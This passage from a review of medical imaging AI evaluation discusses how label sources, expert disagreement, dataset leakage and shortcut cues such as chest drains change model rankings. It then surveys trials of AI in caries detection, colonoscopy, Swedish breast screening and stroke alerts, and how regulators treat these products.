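Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals using both the images and the written reports. Two consultant radiologists marked 12 findings on each image as present, uncertain or absent, without seeing the report or the patient's history. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the reports without seeing the images. The team did much the same with 735 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, but nobody settled disagreements there, so a finding counted as present if either reader had marked it.

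Most of the findings were too rare for comparing models. The Cambridge image labels include only four cases of pneumothorax, for example. Fytas and colleagues therefore concentrated on four findings with at least 50 cases:

- atelectasis, the partial collapse of lung tissue
- consolidation, air spaces filled with fluid or other material
- lung opacity, any area of lung that looks whiter than it should
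- pleural effusion, fluid between the lung and the chest wall

The table shows the agreement (kappa) for the Cambridge X-rays. The last column has a range because the team compared the final image labels with each consultant's report labels.

| Finding | Between the two image readings | Between the two report readings | Between image and report labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23–0.25 |
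| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54–0.56 |

The consultants agreed closely on the reports, where the text already states a conclusion, but much less on the images. For atelectasis, one marked 44 images and the other 165. The final labels contain exactly as many positive, uncertain and negative cases as the second consultant's, so the senior radiologist seems to have sided with that consultant throughout. The "expert image label" for atelectasis may therefore be largely one person's opinion.

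Each source had positive labels that the other lacked. Of the images with a positive atelectasis label, 75% had no positive label from the report. Consolidation showed the opposite pattern, with 63% of the positive report labels missing from the image labels. Across all findings, Fytas and colleagues report that 59% of positive image labels were negative in the reports, and 40% of positive report labels were negative in the images. The 59% is probably a little high because its total of 794 positive image labels seems to include 121 images labelled "no finding". Without them, the share would be slightly over half.

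### Why reports and images disagree

The senior radiologist reviewed the disagreements and found that many arose because the image readers did not know the patient's history. A white patch on the lung could be infection, fluid or blood. A radiologist who knows that the patient has a fever and a cough can call it consolidation, while a reader with only the image may call it only "lung opacity". In the MIMIC-CXR labels, the two image readers marked oedema (fluid in the lungs) on seven and three of the 735 X-rays, but the radiologists who wrote the reports recorded it in their descriptions of 106. Those radiologists may often have known that the patient had heart failure.

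Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that radiologists also often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. A radiologist may not mention a little atelectasis in someone with a broken hip, for example, which could explain why so much atelectasis appears only in the image labels.

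Even a single report can supply two different labels. The "Findings" section usually describes what the radiologist sees, and the "Impression" section gives an interpretation. In the MIMIC-CXR reports, agreement between labels from the two sections was low, with an average kappa of 0.34 for the four main findings. An enlarged heart appeared in 188 Findings sections but 101 Impressions, whereas pneumonia appeared in 36 Findings sections and 54 Impressions.

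The better label depends partly on who will use the model's output. Fytas and colleagues consider image labels more suitable for testing what a model can detect in the X-ray alone, and report labels more suitable for testing whether it matches an interpretation made in clinical context. A doctor who plans to combine the model's output with the patient's symptoms should probably prefer the image label, to avoid counting those symptoms twice.

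### How the rankings changed

Fytas and colleagues scored 34 models on the Cambridge X-rays. Seventeen were conventional image classifiers, some of them fine-tuned (trained further) on about 13,000 other Cambridge X-rays. Ten were vision-language models, which learn from images paired with report text, fine-tuned on those other X-rays. The last seven were vision-language models used "zero-shot", meaning that without further training they measured how well an image matched phrases such as "persistent atelectasis".

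The next table gives the average AUC under each kind of label and the correlation between the two model rankings. A correlation of 1 means the models are in the same order under both labels, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Finding | Average AUC, image labels | Average AUC, report labels | Rank correlation, all models | Rank correlation, fine-tuned vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
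| Atelectasis | 0.65 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.80–0.87 | 0.20–0.21 |
| Consolidation | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.55–0.63 |
| Lung opacity | 0.77 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.81 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.96 | 0.82–0.83 |

The correlations for all models are less reassuring than they look because they include several models that did no better than chance, which nobody would choose and which would rank near the bottom under any label. Among the fine-tuned vision-language models, which include several of the strongest, the two rankings for atelectasis were almost unrelated.

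A fine-tuned version of the GLoRIA model ranked first for atelectasis under both consultants' report labels and ninth under the image labels. But its AUC under the image labels was 0.73, compared with 0.77 for the best model, and the confidence intervals overlapped. When models are this close, a small change in the labels can move one of them several places. The same problem affects the MIMIC-CXR results for pleural effusion, where the correlation for fine-tuned vision-language models was only 0.32 to 0.36, but all ten had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.94 on the image labels.

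The change for consolidation is more informative. The best model under the image labels, with an AUC of 0.90, was a classifier trained on CheXpert without any Cambridge X-rays. Under the report labels, its AUC was 0.77 and it ranked 13th. Every model that overtook it had been fine-tuned at Cambridge on labels that software had extracted from the hospital's reports, which gave those models an advantage when the test labels came from the same hospital's reports.

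After fine-tuning, one classifier's AUC for consolidation fell from 0.88 to 0.85 on the image labels but rose from 0.75 to 0.78 on one consultant's report labels. A developer with only one of these label sets might have concluded that the extra training did slight harm or that it helped, depending on which set they had. The differences are small, and chance could account for some of them.

Some choices of model did not depend on the label. The fine-tuned version of a model called MRM came first for lung opacity under every set of Cambridge labels and had the best average across the four findings. A hospital looking for one general-purpose model would have chosen fine-tuned MRM whichever labels it used.

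Fytas and colleagues do not consider either kind of label superior, and they did not record what treatment the patients needed. Their study shows that model rankings depend on the label, but not which label best matches treatment. To find that out, researchers would have to score the same models against a third set of labels based on which patients needed treatment.

Another approach is to keep only the images on which the two sources agree. Wei and colleagues did roughly this for REVEAL-CXR. It makes the labels more reliable, but it excluded 619 of their 1,000 X-rays. The readers agreed least about airspace opacity (kappa 0.48, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for most other findings), so the selection probably removed many of the cases where a doctor would most want a second opinion.

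### Giving partial credit when experts disagree

Benchmark builders could instead keep the disputed images and record how many experts saw the finding. A majority vote treats an image that six of ten experts call positive the same as one that all ten call positive. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) uses "soft" versions of the usual scores, which preserve this difference.

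Soft AUC counts each image as *p* of a positive case and 1 − *p* of a negative one, where *p* is the share of experts who call the image positive. Each pair of images contributes the *p* of the image the model ranks higher multiplied by the 1 − *p* of the image it ranks lower. The soft AUC is the sum of these contributions divided by the product of the total *p* and the total 1 − *p* over all images. If the experts are unanimous about every image, it equals the ordinary AUC.

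Suppose ten experts look at four images. All ten call image A positive, six call B positive, four call C positive and none calls D positive. By majority vote, A and B are positive and C and D are negative.

| Model's ranking, highest first | Ordinary AUC | Soft AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| B, D, A, C | 0.75 | 0.39 |

The second and third rankings each get one pair wrong under the majority labels, so their ordinary AUCs are equal. But the second swaps two images on which the experts disagreed, while the third puts an image that everyone called negative above one that everyone called positive. Soft AUC penalises the third far more. Soft scores tend to be lower than ordinary ones because even the best possible ranking can fall short of 1, as it does here with 0.84.

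Lionetti and colleagues used soft AUC to rescore ten models from the CheXpert leaderboard on test images that eight experts had labelled. For an enlarged heart, the model that ranked first on ordinary AUC dropped to sixth, and the fourth-placed model moved up to first. The leaders for consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion stayed first. As at Cambridge, the models' scores were very close, with soft AUCs for an enlarged heart between 0.822 and 0.836.

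A ranking is also more useful if it would stay the same with a different sample of experts. Lionetti and colleagues tested this by resampling the experts' answers 1,000 times for each of nine tasks and ranking four simpler models each time. The soft version of average precision gave significantly more stable rankings in eight of the nine tasks, but soft AUC did so in only three.

Soft scores account for disagreement between experts but do not add information the experts lacked. If the experts saw only the image, their votes cannot show how they would have voted had they known the patient had a fever. Nor does a vote of six out of ten mean a 60% chance of disease, let alone a 60% chance that treatment would help. Lionetti and colleagues write that the full clinical impact of soft scores remains to be assessed.

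### Labels from the wrong admission

Fytas and colleagues had a report about the same X-ray, but in a dataset that combines images with hospital records, the label may describe a different visit. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) audited such a dataset in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*. It has 29,083 MIMIC-CXR X-rays from 10,479 patients, with labels for eight diagnoses.

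Bui's team traced the labels back to the hospital's diagnosis codes. The dataset's builders had apparently searched the codes from one admission per patient for certain keywords, then copied the results to all of that patient's X-rays. As a result, 36.0% of the X-rays had labels from their own admission, 31.9% had labels from an earlier one, and 32.0% had labels from a later one, when the patient might have developed a disease that was absent at the time of the X-ray. When Bui's team applied the same keywords to the correct admission, at least one label changed for 36.8% of the X-rays.

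The keywords caused further errors. Only 11.1% of the patients labelled with tuberculosis had a code for the disease itself, and many of the others had a code for a skin-test reaction or a past infection. The search for lung cancer matched codes for cancer anywhere in the body, so only 14.4% of the patients with that label had a cancer that started in the lung. The most common match for "fracture" was a code for osteoporosis "without current pathological fracture".

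In a benchmark on the original labels, X-rays from the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets, with identical labels and record values. A model could therefore identify the patient and repeat the label, and a lookup table that did this scored almost as well as the best model. This overlap could explain why a few facts from the records, such as age, heart rate and blood counts, appeared to predict the diagnoses far better than the X-rays did.

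Bui and colleagues then corrected these problems one at a time. The table shows F2 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are correct, giving more weight to sensitivity. The last column shows the score from flagging every X-ray for every diagnosis.

| Labels | Same patients in training and test? | Records only | X-ray only | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 0.791 | 0.283 | 0.282 |
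| Original | No | 0.280 | 0.296 | 0.282 |
| From the correct admission | No | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.291 |
| Correct admission, keyword errors removed | No | 0.193 | 0.240 | 0.186 |

Most of the reversal came from separating the patients. Correcting the labels then widened the X-ray's lead from 0.016 to 0.047. The comparison is imperfect because the first row uses simpler image features than the others, and the image network in the other rows was originally trained on 96.6% of these X-rays, without labels.

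A model given only the patient's age and earlier diagnoses did better than either, with F2 scores of 0.439 on the labels from the correct admission and 0.371 after the keyword corrections. This fits the Cambridge finding that a label written with knowledge of the patient partly reflects the patient's history. The corrected labels are still diagnosis codes, so they do not show what treatment each patient needed.

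### Pneumothoraces that already have a drain

For pneumothorax, the label closer to the treatment decision is easier to identify. Most of the images labelled "pneumothorax" in ChestX-ray14 show patients who already have a chest drain. To test how this affects a model's score, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took a network trained on the collection and had a radiologist record which of the test images labelled "pneumothorax" contained a drain.

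The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, close to the published result for the original version. It was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. A program that detected only drains would find the 80% of pneumothorax cases that had one and miss all the untreated cases.

Wrong labels may account for part of the gap. Positive predictive value, the share of positives that are correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without, in line with Oakden-Rayner's earlier review. If 40% of the "pneumothorax" images without a drain really show no pneumothorax, even a perfect detector would rank them no higher than other negative images, and its AUC for the group would be about

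0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

By that measure, 0.77 is not far from the best possible score. The calculation is rough, partly because the 60% may come from very few images.

Later evidence shows more directly that networks respond to the drain itself. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks consistently gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains in both ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, whether or not the images had a pneumothorax label. Wrong labels alone are therefore unlikely to explain the higher scores.

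The same thing can happen when the image shows no drain or other sign of treatment. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which a tired doctor is presumably also more likely to miss.

Benchmark builders can label such subgroups in advance and report a score for each, but they have to know which ones matter. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find the subgroups automatically by grouping pneumothorax images that had similar features in the network. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. The method was less successful on X-rays of the arm and hand, so a person would still have to check the groups.

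*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites treated patients as one of the weaknesses of ChestX-ray14 and repeats its main test on the SIIM-ACR images, in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax. The outlines confirm that air is present, but they don't show whether a drain is already removing it. A separate score for patients without a drain would be closer to the treatment decision, although many of these patients would never need a drain, like most of the conservative group in Brown's trial.

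## Does more accurate detection improve care? The case for trials and their results

Even with the right label, a benchmark scores a model working alone. In a clinic, the output goes to a doctor, who may overlook it, distrust it or follow it too readily, and the patient gains only if the doctor does something that helps. Supporters of the fifth view think these later steps are too uncertain to infer from a score, so they want researchers to measure them, preferably in trials that randomly assign doctors to work with or without the model, or patients to receive care with or without it.

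### Six levels of evidence

This view is older than modern imaging AI. In *The Efficacy of Diagnostic Imaging* (1991), Fryback and Thornbury sorted the evidence for imaging tests into six levels. The last column applies them to a hypothetical program that marks tooth decay on X-rays.

| Level | Kind of efficacy | What researchers would check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical | Does the program run reliably on ordinary X-rays? |
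| 2 | Diagnostic accuracy | How often are its marks correct? |
| 3 | Diagnostic thinking | Do dentists change their diagnoses? |
| 4 | Therapeutic | Do they choose different treatments? |
| 5 | Patient outcome | Do patients keep their teeth longer, or have less pain? |
| 6 | Societal | Is the benefit worth what society pays for it? |

Benchmark scores belong at level 2. Fryback and Thornbury argued that a test generally has to succeed at the lower levels to succeed at the higher ones, but that success at a lower level does not guarantee success at a higher one.

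Suppose a model raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% in a group with 100 diseased patients, so it finds ten more of them. Doctors believe the model in eight of these cases and change the treatment in five. If the new treatment helps one patient in five, the ten extra detections help one person. The net benefit is smaller still if the model also raises more false alarms and these cause harm.

### Assumptions that no benchmark can test

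*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) divides the assumptions behind a benchmark into two kinds. Task assumptions concern whether the test resembles real use, and a better benchmark can fix them. Outcome assumptions concern what people do with the model's answer and whether that helps. Testing these requires data on behaviour and outcomes, which no benchmark contains.

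Their main example is a study by Bean and colleagues of language models that give medical advice. Given a complete description written by doctors, the models named a correct condition 95% of the time. When members of the public consulted the models about written scenarios and then answered for themselves, the figure was 34%, no better than for people without a model. Raman and colleagues break the fall into steps:

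| Conditions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Doctor-written description, one prompt | 95% |
| Description written by an ordinary user, one prompt | 83% |
| Back-and-forth conversation | 64% |
| The user gives the final answer | 34% |

A benchmark with ordinary users' questions and longer conversations could have revealed the first 31 points of the drop. The other 30 points depend on whether people act on what the model tells them. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, a shorter version of the argument, notes that a correct diagnosis of appendicitis doesn't help a patient who dismisses it.

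The even split is weak evidence because it comes from one study. The last 30 points are also what remained after subtracting the others, so they include anything else that went wrong. Radiologists are better placed than the public to judge a model's answer, but imaging benchmarks rest on the same two kinds of assumption, about the task and about outcomes. Test images from the wrong scanners are a fixable problem with the task. Whether radiologists will act on a correct flag and whether patients will benefit from treatment of the extra cases are questions about outcomes.

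Bean's study is also relevant to the choice of label, because the models chose the right course of action, such as self-care or going to hospital, only 56% of the time even when working alone from complete descriptions.

Raman and colleagues propose starting with a benchmark, checking the task assumptions on a small sample of real use, and saving behavioural studies and trials for the important outcome assumptions that earlier research has not settled. In large-vessel stroke, for example, trials have already shown that removing the clot helps, so the main thing left to test is whether software gets patients to the procedure sooner.

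### Tooth decay: more lesions found, more teeth drilled

Dental researchers have measured treatment choices directly. In a trial led by Sarah Mertens at the Charité hospital in Berlin, 22 dentists each examined 20 bitewing X-rays, which show the crowns of the back teeth. They used a commercial program, dentalXrai Pro, on a randomly chosen half of the X-rays. For each area of decay, they chose no treatment, non-invasive treatment such as fluoride varnish, sealing the area with resin, or invasive treatment such as a filling.

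The dentists' sensitivity rose with the program, but according to DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists' ability to detect caries*, the gain was clear only for decay confined to the enamel, the tooth's hard outer layer. Such early decay can often be stopped without drilling, yet the share of invasive treatment choices for it rose from 17% to 24%. For decay that had just reached the dentin underneath, the share rose from 55% to 66%.

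An expert panel in Amsterdam was far less inclined than the Berlin dentists to fill enamel lesions. Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, had three dental radiologists agree on a treatment for every tooth surface on 25 bitewings. The panel recommended a filling for 2 of 96 enamel lesions and monitoring for 87. For decay in the outer dentin, it recommended a filling for 35 of 52 lesions (67%), about as often as the Berlin dentists did with AI. The panel saw different X-rays and knew nothing about the patients, but the difference over enamel lesions suggests that many of the Berlin dentists' fillings for them were unnecessary even without AI, and a program that finds more enamel decay gives such dentists more lesions to fill.

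In *Cost-effectiveness of AI for caries detection*, Schwendicke, Mertens and colleagues (2022) used the detection rates and treatment choices from the trial (23 dentists, by their count) to simulate what happened to back teeth from the age of 31 to the end of the patient's life. With or without AI, the teeth lasted an average of 49 years and treatment cost about €330 per tooth. AI was the more cost-effective option in 41% of the simulations, and working without it in 43%.

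According to Schwendicke and colleagues, the invasive treatments added costs and cancelled out the possible advantage of finding decay earlier. A filling can fail and need replacing, and each replacement tends to leave less of the tooth. If the researchers had assumed that dentists would treat early decay non-invasively, instead of using the treatments the dentists chose, the simulation would probably have favoured AI.

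This result counts against the view that a model should get the finding right and leave the rest to the clinician. These clinicians had the finding but, at least for enamel decay, often seem to have handled it badly. Both teams propose that the software also help with treatment, for example by suggesting a treatment based on the lesion's depth. The evidence is limited because the dentists were looking at X-rays of people they would never treat and the lifetime results are simulated. Bias in the software's favour is unlikely to explain the result, even though Falk Schwendicke, the senior researcher, co-founded the project that produced the software, as Dental Tribune's *study highlights how artificial intelligence can be used for detection of caries* notes.

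### Root infections: fewer false alarms

A later trial of the same product had a different result. *Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies* (Pul, Tichy and colleagues, 2025) tested it on dark areas around the tips of tooth roots, which can indicate an infection and a need for root-canal treatment. Thirty dentists in Germany and Turkey assessed 50 panoramic X-rays, half of them with AI, and the team checked their answers against three-dimensional CT.

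The false-positive rate fell from 4.3% to 2.0%. Sensitivity was 46.0% without AI and 45.8% with it, so the dentists missed more than half of the lesions either way. Sensitivity rose from 44.0% to 49.1% among the 17 most junior dentists but fell from 50.8% to 41.4% among the seven most senior.

Treatment choices became slightly more conservative:

| Choice | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and see | 20.7% | 23.0% |
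| Further tests | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Root-canal or other invasive treatment | 29.0% | 26.8% |

Pul and colleagues stress this shift in their conclusions, but it was not statistically significant in their main tests (*p* = 0.265 and *p* = 0.062). The drop in false alarms may matter more. The dentists marked 1,450 teeth as diseased without AI and 1,095 with it. The rates of invasive treatment, 29.0% without AI and 26.8% with it, are presumably shares of these marked teeth, because the dentists marked only 6% to 8% of all teeth. If so, the number of teeth to be treated invasively fell from about 420 to about 293, or by 30%. Most of that fall would come from dentists marking fewer teeth, and very little from their treating each marked tooth differently.

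Pul and colleagues also cite a review that puts the average sensitivity of AI for these lesions at 94%, measured mostly against experts' markings on the same kind of image. Dentists using AI found fewer than half of the lesions visible on CT, which the review alone would not have led readers to expect. Part of the difference comes from the stricter reference standard, because some lesions that show on CT cannot be seen on a panoramic X-ray.

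Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center planned a trial that should add to this evidence. It would compare 25 participants' treatment recommendations for tooth decay with and without AI, and finish in June 2026. BiotechHunter's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Dentists' Decision-Making Process During Caries Detection*, a copy of the registry entry, still lists the trial as not yet recruiting and gives no results.

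### Colonoscopy: more polyps, but how many fewer cancers?

Far more people have taken part in trials of AI in colonoscopy. The software marks possible polyps on the live video. Doctors mainly want to find and remove adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (2025), a position statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, summarises 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. None of the trials measured whether CADe reduced the number of people who got cancer. To estimate this, Hassan, Repici and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in their sixties for ten years after a colonoscopy. The table shows the trial and simulation results on the same scale.

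| Per 10,000 people | Without AI | With AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 3,670 | 4,470 | Trials |
| At least one advanced growth found | 1,150 | 1,270 | Trials |
| Harmless type of polyp found | 2,880 | 3,400 | Trials |
| Colorectal cancers in ten years | 82 | 71 | Simulation |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer in ten years | 15 | 13 | Simulation |

With AI, doctors also put 635 more people per 10,000 under surveillance, which means repeat colonoscopies because of earlier findings. By these figures, doctors would find adenomas in about 73 more people, and put 58 more under surveillance, for each cancer they prevented.

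Even the figure of 11 prevented cancers depends on a questionable inference from a surrogate endpoint, the number of adenomas found. The simulation relied on observational data showing that patients of doctors who find more adenomas are less likely to develop cancer later. It therefore treats an adenoma found by the software as equivalent to one found by a more thorough doctor. But thorough doctors may also be better at spotting flat or hidden growths and at removing them completely. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* (Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas, 2026) reports that the software's extra finds are mostly 5 mm or smaller. Small adenomas are less likely to become cancer. If the extra adenomas matter less than the simulation's calculation implies, AI prevents fewer than 11 cancers.

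The ten-year limit could make the estimate too low, because an adenoma removed at 60 might have become a cancer at 75. The simulation also assumed that everybody attends every examination.

Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested the software in Taiwan with doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. Their trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomly assigned 1,356 people and found that detection with AI was no worse than without it. Detection rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup of people who had tested positive for blood in the stool. Tiny adenomas accounted for the gain, and patients in this subgroup ended up with more intensive surveillance under US guidelines.

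### One body of evidence, three recommendations

In 2025, three expert panels considered the same review and simulation and came to different conclusions.

- Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, wrote the guideline for *The BMJ*, a medical journal. They suggest not using AI routinely.
- The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) makes no recommendation either way.
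- The European society's statement recommends AI for screening and surveillance, after a vote of 13 to 6.

The AGA and *BMJ* panels barely disagreed about the facts. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that the two organizations worked on the evidence review together, and Shahnaz Sultan, who led the AGA's guideline, also co-wrote *The BMJ*'s guideline and the simulation. Both recommendations are "weak", which means the panels expected well-informed patients to make different choices.

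The AGA's panel used the same grading system as *The BMJ*'s panel but required more certainty before making any recommendation (Sultan, 2025, *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*). AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* rates the overall certainty of the evidence on cancers and cancer deaths as very low. It reports that the software finds more adenomas but calls this a surrogate outcome.

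The other two panels were willing to advise on weak evidence, but they weighed it differently. Foroutan and colleagues thought the burdens, such as extra colonoscopies, were likely to affect many patients, while the benefits were small and uncertain. The European majority put more weight on the chance of avoiding cancer. Both panels appealed to what most patients would want, but neither had a study of patients' views on AI in colonoscopy. So they were guessing how much burden patients would accept for the benefit, an exchange rate like the one in the net benefit formula. If the simulation is about right, someone who thinks preventing one cancer is worth putting 58 people under extra surveillance should side with the European majority.

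The recommendations also cover different patients: *The BMJ*'s includes people who have a colonoscopy because of symptoms, whereas the European one is limited to screening and surveillance. The make-up of the panels may have mattered too. *The BMJ*'s 21 members included three patient partners and seven specialists in research methods. The European panel consisted of society members with expertise in colonoscopy who had applied to join, and those with financial ties to makers of the software could not vote. Four changed votes would have reversed the panel's 13 to 6 decision.

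### What a definitive trial would cost

Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas call randomised trials of long-term outcomes such as cancer incidence impractical, slow and prohibitively expensive. The simulation's estimate supports this. A simple trial would need to follow about 100,000 people in each group for ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82 to 71 cancers per 10,000.

By then the software would be ten years old. Sultan has described current products as "version 1.0", good at finding polyps that are easy to see, and thinks "version 4.0" will be needed before everyone should use them (Patient Care Online, 2025). Products on sale at the same time may also differ. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes two analyses that each combined 48 randomised trials. In one, two products found significantly more sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that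 doctors easily miss, but in the other no product did. According to the review, different software versions may be one reason nobody can yet rank the products.

The dental software may have changed in this way. The trial in Berlin used version 1.0.4, with which dentists found more decay. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues tested version 3.0.12.3, and experienced users found less:

| | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
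|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six students | 59% | 60% | 95% | 97% |
| Six general dentists | 72% | 64% | 92% | 97% |
| Six dental radiologists | 78% | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| Software alone | – | 55% | – | 99% |

The software was more cautious than any of the groups, and its users became more cautious with it. They also became more confident, even in their wrong answers. The software version may not fully explain the result, because the X-rays and the experts who labelled them were also different, and everyone read the images first without AI and then with it. Still, a clinic that bought the current version because of the 2021 trial might see the opposite effect from the one it expected.

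These are good arguments against making every product wait for a ten-year trial, but they don't justify relying on benchmark scores alone. A study of only 22 dentists, each reading 20 X-rays, found that better detection could lead to more drilling, and a study of that size can be repeated for a new version. Raman and colleagues similarly answer the complaint about cost by arguing that checks on the task need only a few samples and show which expensive studies are worth doing. Large trials can also be cheaper than expected when a health service already invites everyone and records their outcomes.

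### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, used such a system. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual European practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

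Hernström and colleagues reported the detection results in 2025. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the main outcome, interval cancers, those found after a clear mammogram and before the next screening.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| of which in situ | 68 | 45 |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |
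| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening, are a much better test of screening than the number of cancers found, because overdiagnosis inflates the number found but cannot reduce interval cancers. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse than the usual method by this measure, and it did. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

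The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it does not by itself show that women benefited. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so 65 more women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer. AI found some of those cancers earlier than the next screening would have. Others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding harmless cancers raises it. Adding 65 harmless cancers to the 262 that screening found in the comparison group would raise its sensitivity from 73.8% to 77.9%, more than half of the way to the AI group's figure, without benefiting any of the women.

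Some results suggest that the disease AI found was not all harmless. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the AI group had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 against 59). If AI mostly found cancers early, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next round of screening, so those results would help. The trial was not designed to show whether fewer women die.

The best-supported benefit is the 44% fall in readings. A screening programme short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system for that reason alone. Fryback and Thornbury's levels don't fit this case very well, since software only as accurate as a second radiologist can still be worth having if it frees that radiologist for other patients.

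MASAI also supports both sides of the argument about speed. Within five years of enrolling the first woman, it produced a result that matters to patients, but that result applies to a 2021 version of one product in one part of Sweden.

### Faster alerts for stroke

It is easier to make the case for software that detects large-vessel occlusion, because doctors already know that quick treatment helps. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) tested whether automatic alerts speed up treatment at four stroke centres in the Houston area. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the hospitals start without the software and switch it on one after another in random order. This lets researchers compare the periods before and after the switch while allowing for gradual improvement across all the hospitals.

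The analysis covered 243 patients who had a thrombectomy. With the software, the time from arriving at the hospital to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The odds of being independent after 90 days did not clearly differ (odds ratio 1.3, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 4.0).

That interval is too wide to show much about whether patients benefited. In the thrombectomy trials, the share of patients who ended up independent fell by five percentage points for each hour of delay. At that rate, saving 11 minutes should raise the share by a little under one point, or roughly one more independent person for every 107 treated. A trial would need about 45,000 patients per group to confirm a gain that small. It makes more sense here to measure the minutes saved and use the earlier trials to estimate their benefit. Time saved is also a surrogate endpoint,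 but it has far better support than the number of tiny adenomas detected.

The study included only people who had the procedure, so it cannot show whether the software found patients whom doctors would otherwise have missed, or how many false alarms it sent.

A much larger Chinese trial, GOLDEN BRIDGE II, tested software that analysed brain scans, suggested the likely cause of a patient's stroke and recommended ways to prevent another. The researchers randomly assigned 77 hospitals with 21,603 patients to use the software or continue as usual. In results presented in February 2024, 2.9% of patients in the AI hospitals had a new stroke, heart attack or other vascular event within three months, compared with 3.9% in the others. This is the kind of evidence that supporters of trials ask for, but the difference cannot be credited to image reading alone, because the software's advice on prevention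 may account for most of it.

### What marketed products can show

Few products have had similar evaluation. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology: 173 commercially available products and their scientific evidence* (2025), Antonissen and colleagues searched for published studies of every radiology product in a European register and sorted the studies by Fryback and Thornbury's levels. They compared the results with those of a review that some of the same researchers did in 2020.

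| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products on the European market | 100 | 173 |
| With any peer-reviewed evidence | 36% | 66% |
| With evidence at level 3 or above | 18% | 31% |
| Studies independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Studies that collected data prospectively | 19% | 16% |

So about 54 of the 173 products had evidence above diagnostic accuracy. Fewer are known to help patients, because level 3 includes studies that showed only that radiologists changed their diagnoses. The search ended in March 2023, before the first MASAI results came out, and the evidence has probably improved since then. But the share of studies at the higher levels had stayed at just under a quarter since 2020, so most of the added studies were still at the lower levels.

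### What regulators require

Companies can sell these products without better evidence because regulators rarely demand it. In the United States, most imaging software reaches the market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The company usually submits evidence of the software's accuracy on stored images, and sometimes a study of how well doctors read images with its help. It does not normally have to show that patients do better.

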